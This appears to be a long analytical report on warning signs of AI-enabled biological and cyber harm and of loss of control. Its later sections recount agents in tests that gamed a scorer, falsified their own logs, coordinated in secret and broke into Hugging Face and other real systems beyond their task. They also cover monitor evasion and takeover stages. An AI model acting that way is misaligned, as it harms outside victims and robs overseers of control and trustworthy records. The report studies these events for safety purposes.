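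Expert-level test results arrive much faster, since a developer can run a written test on every new model. But they are now less useful as a warning, because another high score adds little information once every new model beats the experts. On a virology test where experts averaged 0.22 out of 1, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. Hong's trial also showed that strong test results need not lead to success in a laboratory, at least for novices.

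Blocked misuse attempts provide evidence about people's intentions, which tests of a model cannot provide. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a case in which the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more harmful. People who plan a secret attack don't usually apply for grants, so the case may tell us more about risky science than about terrorism. It also shows how hard it can be to infer a person's purpose from a request.

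Counts of blocked attempts are also hard to compare over time. In August 2026, Anthropic cut biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because its filters were stopping too many harmless requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A chart of blocks would show a steep fall that month even if the number of attackers had stayed the same.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological and chemical weapons filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access, from May 2025 to April 2026. No company counts attempts made with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, when someone runs it on their own computer.

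Screening orders for synthetic DNA could provide a warning closer to an attack. Suppliers make DNA to a laboratory's specifications and can check both the sequence and the customer before they fill an order. Someone who places a suspicious order has gone further than someone who only asks a chatbot a question, whichever AI system they used. A rise in such orders would be worrying, but legitimate researchers who study dangerous diseases can trigger the same checks. To use orders as a warning sign, suppliers would need to pool their records and separate unexplained requests from ordinary research.

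Attacks are too rare to serve as a warning sign. The first successful attack with AI help could be the catastrophe, and a long period without attacks reveals little about whether the danger has grown. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a serious biological attack happens on average once every 25 years, and that AI triples this rate. The chance of five years without an attack would fall from 82% to 55%. Five years without an attack would still be more likely than not, so an observer who counted only attacks would probably see no change.

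## Cyberattacks: how AI changes attack and defence

Almost every large program contains mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let outsiders read, change or stop things they shouldn't have access to. If someone reports a vulnerability, the program's maintainers can write a fix, called a patch, and send it to users. An attacker who finds the vulnerability, or learns of it before users have installed the patch, can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

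AI can speed up finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws. The danger depends on which of these speeds up most and on how long patches take to reach vulnerable computers.

### The race to install a patch

A patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing it reveals that the old version had a flaw. To give users time to install patches, people who find a flaw follow a software industry convention, described in an Anthropic update on its security work, of publishing the details 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner.

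Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a program's users install a patch within 40 days and that attackers need 30 days to turn the patch into a working exploit. The typical user is then exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days, the exposure rises to 37 days. An AI system that wrote the patch in an hour instead of a week would help against attackers who had already found the flaw themselves, but it would not shorten those 37 days, because they begin only after the patch is released.

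Unlike biological attacks, cyberattacks happen every day, so analysts can compare predictions with what attackers do. Defenders also benefit more directly from the same skill that attackers use. A model that finds a software flaw for an attacker could have found it for the maintainer, who can fix it and send the patch to millions of machines. The harm also varies more, since the same exploit could stop a games server or a hospital's records system.

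### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that this ability would soon spread to people who might not use it safely. Anthropic instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

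Anthropic's examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Maintainers have patched both. But companies naturally publicise their best results, and two old flaws don't show how much better the model is than its predecessors.

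*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines public evidence from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch found it much harder to tell whether the model was a practical advance in finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked tool for transferring data, the model found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

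Epoch thinks the model's main advantages in this area are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, both of which save human reviewers time. Part of the improvement comes from its skill at attack, because a model that can build an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, where it had to carry out an attack with many steps by itself. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models. According to Epoch, Mythos Preview succeeded on one of the simulations in three of ten attempts, and no other model succeeded at all. Quinn, a journalist who covered the tests, stressed that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended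 systems. This limits what the tests show, although many organisations that people depend on do not have well-defended systems.

Anthropic's restriction was temporary. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards, and in October it opened three levels of access for security professionals who qualify. The value of the delay therefore depends on how many flaws defenders repaired in the meantime.

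### Finding has outpaced repair

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is the public register of known software flaws, and its entries are called CVEs. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted searches for flaws.

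Anthropic accounts for little of the increase. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits the company with 442 entries, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had used two of them.

The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, and flaws that AI finds don't seem unusually dangerous. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck traced to AI tools, or 1.3%, according to its *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concluded AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

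Attacks can increase even when only a small share of known flaws is exploited. Cisco's security researchers found that recorded flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the American government's catalogue of exploited flaws rose by 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third, even though attackers were using more flaws. Google's researchers also found an increase, recording 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

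Maintainers have fixed software flaws more slowly than AI has found them. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity checked the company's public ledger, which lists some of these flaws, and found 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic's dashboard shows more fixes for the same date, with 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported. Anthropic leaves details of a flaw out of the ledger until its disclosure period ends, which may explain some of the difference.

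A post on Openwall's security mailing list (2026) preserves an earlier version of the dashboard, so readers can see the change over five months.

| Anthropic's dashboard | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, patched | 97 | 629 |
| Still without a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched a larger share of the reports over time, but the number of unpatched ones tripled. Not all of the 4,458 reports describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received. He rejected 19 and rated six as minor. The backlog of dangerous flaws is therefore smaller than the table's figure, though maintainers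 still have to read the false reports.

Garrity calls the fix count a "staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, thinks only part of the criticism is justified, and points out that flaws Microsoft or Cisco find and patch in their own products never appear in Anthropic's ledger. The ledger therefore can't measure how much Glasswing has achieved overall, but it is better evidence of how slowly people can check and repair flaws in open-source projects. Anthropic agrees that people are the bottleneck. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes more than 29,000 suspected flaws, of which the company had been able to review about 6,000.

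AI can help with repair too. The security firm Trail of Bits runs a project that sends maintainers proposed fixes along with its bug reports. Of the 2,036 potential bugs it has reported across 70 codebases, maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 (23%), and fixes for another 213 are pending. That share is nearly twice Anthropic's, although the two projects cover different software and count different things. Checking a finished fix is probably less work for a maintainer than writing one from a description of the problem.

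Cisco's researchers expect the surge in discoveries of software vulnerabilities to level off once AI has worked through old code. This seems plausible for programs that change slowly, but developers keep adding new code, and AI now writes much of it.

### Open-weight models

Anthropic could limit who used Mythos Preview because the model ran on computers the company controlled or supervised. Nobody can limit who uses an open-weight model, so any head start from restricting access can last only until open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI estimated this lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

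If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, they would match Mythos Preview, from April 2026, in October or early November. They may take longer, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. Even so, defenders' head start was probably short compared with the amount of patching needed. At the start of November, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

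The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, to make it less useful to attackers. The model's weights became public on 4 November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept most of its improvement over it.

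One likely reason is that skill at attack depends heavily on general ability. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to its strength in programming and reasoning, which ordinary customers also want. Removing examples of attacks leaves those abilities in place. Users can also train a downloaded model further, and some might restore what Moonshot took out.

### What would make a cyberattack catastrophic

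Cybercrime already costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year, according to a tentative estimate from Anthropic. This cost is spread over many victims, most of whom recover. A single attack can also be very expensive without being a catastrophe.

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool belonging to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that hijacking the tool was the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI. The theft was large, but it transferred money rather than disabling services such as power stations or hospitals.

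The NotPetya attack of June 2017 came closer to a catastrophe. It used a worm, a malicious program that spreads between computers on its own. The worm entered through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and made the data on infected machines unusable. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), in Wired, cites a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. The shipping company Maersk lost most of its computer network, and lorries queued outside ports that could no longer process their cargo. Microsoft had patched one of the main flaws the worm used three months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed the patch on all their computers.

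NotPetya spread so far because many organisations ran the same software. It also reached computers that controlled physical work, such as moving shipping containers. A catastrophic attack would probably have to do both on a larger scale, for example by cutting power or water to tens of millions of people. The outage would also have to last, because a day without electricity is costly, but after several weeks hospitals run out of fuel and cities run short of clean water.

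The usual reason to doubt that cyberattacks will cause a catastrophe is that victims can recover from them, whereas deaths in an epidemic are permanent. Engineers can wipe a computer and reload its data from a copy, and staff can work on paper in the meantime. After the NotPetya attack in 2017, Maersk installed about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days.

However, Maersk's recovery involved a good deal of luck. According to Greenberg, the company could rebuild a central part of its network only because one copy had survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the worm arrived. Maersk could also draw on suppliers, electricity and outside specialists, which would be scarcer if an attack hit thousands of organisations that depend on one another. Cyberattacks can cause physical damage, as Stuxnet did when it broke centrifuges, and this takes longer to repair. An electricity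 company may wait more than a year for a large replacement transformer, and some harm is permanent, such as deaths during a power cut.

AI could make such an attack more likely. Skilled labour limits how many targets a group can handle at once, and agents that do the work of skilled attackers would loosen that limit. But defenders could use similar agents to rebuild their systems. Victims have recovered from nearly every attack so far, and a catastrophe would require a combination of failures that has not yet occurred. Criminals who want a ransom need victims who can pay, so the most plausible sources of a catastrophe are a state at war and a worm that spreads further than its makers intended. NotPetya, a worm that Western governments blamed on the Russian military, also hit Russian companies.

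### Warning signs

The time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploitation is a fairly direct measure of how the race between attackers and defenders is going. VulnCheck found that the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication also fell, from about 29% to 23%. Attackers seem to have become faster at exploiting public flaws without relying more on secret ones.

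This pattern may arise because, as Google's researchers suggest, attackers find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than to search for new flaws. An AI research agent working for defenders had found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. In February 2026, one group exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within the week.

Part of the fall in the median could also result from the surge in discoveries. If twice as many flaws are new, more of the flaws that attackers exploit will be new as well. The choice of method matters even more. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a figure from the security firm Rapid7 that looks very different from an 80-day median. Analysts can therefore learn very little from comparing two series, although a change within one series is still informative.

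Repair backlogs show how exposed defenders are before an attack begins. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in the American catalogue of exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to patch was 43 days. These figures come from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, as summarised in Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. This backlog is more worrying than Anthropic's, because attackers are known to use these flaws. The median is also only two days short of the 45 that industry convention allows. Organisations can't install every patch at once, because a rushed patch can break a working system. American officials said this happened in one of the outages of November 2026.

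The share of flaws that attackers exploit is a weaker warning sign, because a surge in harmless discoveries lowers it regardless of how many attacks take place. Microsoft's patches covered an average of about 100 flaws a month before June, but its October 2026 release covered 1,415, of which attackers had already exploited one. The number of exploited flaws is more informative, but it gives equal weight to a flaw in an obscure program and one in software that runs half the world's servers. It also leaves out attackers who get in by deceiving an employee.

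Autonomous attacks would be the clearest sign that AI had ended the shortage of skilled labour that limits attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty targets, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The group succeeded in a small number of cases, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or overstated what it had found. In May 2026, Google described the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the criminals had planned to use it on many victims, but that their own errors probably hindered them.

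These errors are useful to track because an attack that needs human correction at every stage is hard to run against thousands of targets. Claude models have since broken into real systems during tests that went wrong, so the ability exists outside simulations. Counts of autonomous attacks will probably become less reliable as that ability spreads. Anthropic could describe the Chinese campaign in detail because the attackers used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, investigators would have had to infer the AI's role from traces left on the victims' machines.

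## Loss of control: AI systems that act against their operators' intent

In most of the cyberattacks described so far, a person chose the target. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without any human telling them to. Customer checks and other safeguards meant to identify dangerous people could not have stopped these agents.

### Three conditions

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have analysed loss of control in terms of motive, means and opportunity. An AI system must have a motive, in the sense that it tends to behave in ways that pursue ends its operators did not intend, whether or not it has feelings or desires. It must also have the means to pursue those ends effectively, and the opportunity, which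 requires access to something that matters and supervision weak enough for it to carry on.

If any one condition is missing, the danger mostly disappears. A model that often cheats but programs badly causes only minor problems. A skilled model that cheats inside an isolated computer can spoil a test result but do little else, and a skilled model with wide access is useful as long as it does what its operators want. Developers can therefore work on each condition separately, by training the model to behave as intended, limiting its abilities, and containing and monitoring it.

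However, the conditions are linked, because a model with more ability tends to have more opportunity. People give better models more access because a model that can act alone is more useful to them. A model that is good at finding software flaws may also find one in the software meant to contain it. As an illustration, suppose each condition holds in one case out of ten. All three would hold in one case out of 1,000 if they were independent, but in one out of 100 if ability always brought opportunity.

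### The argument from instrumental goals

Philosophers worried about unintended ends long before AI systems could do much as agents. The best-known argument comes from Nick Bostrom, who set out its main claims in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. It has four steps:

1. Intelligence is skill at achieving ends, and almost any end can go with a high level of it. A brilliant system could aim to cure cancer or to count grains of sand.
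2. Some means help with most ends. A system will usually achieve more if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and gets more money, computers and energy. These are called instrumental goals.
3. People own most of the resources and can switch the system off. A system whose ends differ from theirs therefore has a reason to take the resources and disable the switch.
4. If the system is far more capable than people, it will probably succeed.

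The argument doesn't depend on the AI being malicious, but its first step shows only that an AI could have pointless or harmful goals. How likely this is depends on what goals training produces.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenged the claim about instrumental goals in his 2024 paper *Instrumental Divergence*. He worked out which choices a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to make. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and keep more options open for later, but none towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. He concluded that the argument at best weakly supports expecting a catastrophe.

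An agent with random preferences will usually favour the choice that keeps more outcomes available. Suppose the left-hand door leads to one outcome and the right-hand door leads to a later choice between two others. The agent's favourite outcome is behind the right-hand door two times in three, or 99 times in 100 if that door leads to 99 outcomes. Staying switched on resembles the right-hand door if the agent's preferences are mainly about its own actions. If they are about the state of the world, the tendency to favour staying on is weaker, because many different outcomes can also follow after the agent stops running.

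Christian Tarsney partly defended the older view in his 2025 paper *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* He argued that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this often predicts little about an agent's behavior, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-total power. If Tarsney is right, the argument is of little use for predicting what today's systems will do, but more useful for the far more capable systems Bostrom had in mind.

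Real AI systems, though, acquire their tendencies through training rather than at random. Developers train agents on huge numbers of tasks and reward success, which can strengthen any habit that raises the reward, including cheating (known as reward hacking). In one case OpenAI found, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and earned the reward. In one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack, agents probed their surroundings beyond what the task allowed, and did so more often as training went on. Such tendencies can develop without any reasoning about survival or power.

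### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which operates a website where people share AI models and datasets, had no part in running the test that led to the attack. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, as proof.

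OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw did not lead to the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

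In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructed what happened next. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

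The agents soon found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. Submitting that flag would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would also check how they got each flag. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, yet much of the agents' later work aimed to fool or tamper with the check they had inferred.

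That work was surprisingly well organised. An agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of the one that had first asked for help, then sent out hundreds of assignments. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this agent. Because the results would help the others, some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, and several ended their own runs this way.

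On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in. About 700 agents took part. The investigators used AI tools to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts. The agents therefore appeared to be trying to improve their test scores, although the attack could not have done so.

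According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control over part of its systems. Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

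Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent declined to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them apparently small tests. The agents were trying to deceive an imagined scorer, not OpenAI's staff, but staff use the same records to investigate incidents.

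### The limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimated covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and they could not run the research model that led the attack.

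OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

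A less obvious weakness is that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They caught it making errors and too readily adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI's own report also omits the exact instructions the agents received, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

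These limits leave more doubt about the agents' reasons than about the attack itself. Hugging Face published its own account of the break-in, so OpenAI is not the only source for it. The labels for the agents' goals are less reliable, because an AI model assigned them and the investigators had little time to check them.

### How serious the incident was

Cotra also wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was referring to the agents' numbers, cooperation, ambition and willingness to deceive. She fears that a similar jump could lead agents to maintain a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, which she expects them to be capable of within about six months. They might then bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to catch them. Defense One's *July’s breakout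 at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* quotes her warning that another jump of this size could be very dangerous.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But in September 2026 he worried that within six to 12 months, a group of agents with similar misalignment and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He uses this forecast to argue for slowing AI development. The period he named has not yet begun, so the forecast is untested.

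Other readers think the agents were simply too persistent. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay written before the full reports came out, treats the attack as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. OpenAI's technical report describes an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, long running times and messages from other agents happened to coincide. When OpenAI later tested its models with the instructions and software that its customers use, their tendency to break into outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

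That reduction is large but relative, so a widely used agent could still carry out many attacks. If, to use invented figures, an agent attacked outside systems in one test run out of 100 and one customer run out of 10,000, a million customer runs would still produce 100 attacks. The safeguards also don't help when they are left off, as they were in OpenAI's own tests and as they can be by anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Defense One quotes Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, making the same point about open models, though he adds that they have not yet shown any tendency to deceive people.

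Over-persistence is probably the best explanation of how the attack began. It is less convincing as a reason not to worry, because a system that will do almost anything to finish a task can cause great harm without any hostile aim. OpenAI seems to agree, and calls the attack a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Cotra's "halfway" is an impression and not a measurement. The investigators found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people, which a takeover would require them to do for a long time.

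The incident only partly supports the argument from instrumental goals. Agents with a narrow goal started to collect access and information that might be useful later, and 66 of the 100 agents in the sample showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. One agent passed its notes to a successor, so the project continued after its own run. But some agents gave up their own runs to help others, which does not fit a simple drive for survival.

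### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its own tests had also reached real targets in three cases. In August it found a fourth case, which dated from January. In all four, a Claude model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

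In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then reached a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it recognised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

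Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had trusted those statements too much. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model still went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

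These cases fit the over-persistence reading better than the Hugging Face attack does. Each model worked alone and kept to the exercise it had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. They also show how ordinary human error can create an opportunity, since the models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which British government testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions there.

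Newer models behave better in tests. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time. Another test uses a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a model. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5 in 39%.

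The 30% for Mythos 5.1 and the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 come from tests that measure different things, so they don't show a tenfold improvement. The rate in the sandbox test fell sharply, from 39% to 3.1%, but 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, and this evaluation awareness makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. After the summer's disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

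### From a contained incident to a permanent loss

Loss of control covers outcomes of very different severity. The stages below are a rough scale, and a real case might skip one.

| Stage | What it requires | Closest case by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contained misbehaviour | An unintended action that operators can stop and correct | The coding agent that deleted a company's database in 2025 |
| Temporary breakout | Access to outside systems, and supervisors who don't notice in time | The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four incidents |
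| Hidden presence inside a company | Activity that outlasts a single run, a steady supply of computing power, and concealment from people | None known |
| Independent operation | Computers and money that the developer doesn't control, and the ability to survive attempts at removal | None known |
| Permanent loss of human control | Power over whatever people would need to regain control, such as chips, electricity, weapons or the development of new AI | None |

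The Hugging Face attack was a loss of control in the everyday sense, because agents acted against their operators' wishes for days. It does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition, because OpenAI had a clear way to regain control, which was to stop the runs. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and most of them vanished when their runs ended.

To stay hidden inside a company, agents would have to deceive people as well as automated scorers, and keep doing so while staff looked for them with better tools. OpenAI took 11 days to notice the July agents, although the agents showed little sign of trying to hide from its staff. Similar activity had even knocked out one of the company's internal services a few days before the attack.

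Independent operation is harder still. A frontier model needs specialised chips that most hijacked computers lack, so a botnet could spread attacks widely but be unable to run the model. The agents would have to buy or steal access to suitable computers and keep replacing any that defenders took away. Even then, people could disconnect data centres, though this would be very disruptive.

For the loss of control to be permanent, people would have to be unable or unwilling to reverse it. In Cotra's scenario, this depends heavily on human choices. The company keeps supplying computing power and hands more of its work to compromised systems, while governments and armies come to rely on them too. People could also lose influence without any rogue system, through gradual disempowerment.

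Damage is a poor guide to how far along this scale a case is. NotPetya did enormous damage, but it involved no AI acting against its operators. AI agents hidden inside a company might do almost no damage until they had gained enough access to be hard to remove.

### Warning signs

Small incidents are the most direct warning, if someone acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to foresee the July attack. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it did not need to stop. The agents' activity caused the outage on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests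 three days later.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, the developer, did. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to Forlini, OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that the current version of its monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But Anthropic found that one of its own new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

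Tests before release could warn earlier. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed a score that combines 13 aspects of a model's behaviour under three factors:

| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, sycophancy |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyber skills, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
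| Monitoring evasion | Awareness of its situation, hiding its abilities in tests, deception, persuasion, sabotage |

They measure these aspects with 29 sets of tasks and multiply the three factor scores, based on the idea that all the conditions must hold at once. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 would give a result of 0.2, and halving any one factor would halve the result.

To check the score, the researchers ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful aim. They counted a failure when the model achieved the aim and a weaker model acting as monitor didn't notice. The correlation between models' scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. For individual models in individual scenarios, it was 0.57. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite having a similar capability score, which the researchers attribute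 to differences in how well the two evade monitoring.

The correlation of 0.84 is strong, but it is based on only 13 models, five of them from one company's Qwen series. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.54 to 0.95. The researchers also built the simulated cases from the same 13 aspects that the score measures, so some agreement was likely. Nobody can yet compare the score with real losses of control.

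Another gap is that monitoring evasion covers only part of opportunity. It measures how well a model gets past supervision, not how much access its operators give it. A model would get the same score even if someone had accidentally connected it to the internet, as happened in Anthropic's tests. Companies would have to track access and supervision separately, for instance by recording which agents can reach outside systems and how many run without a monitor.

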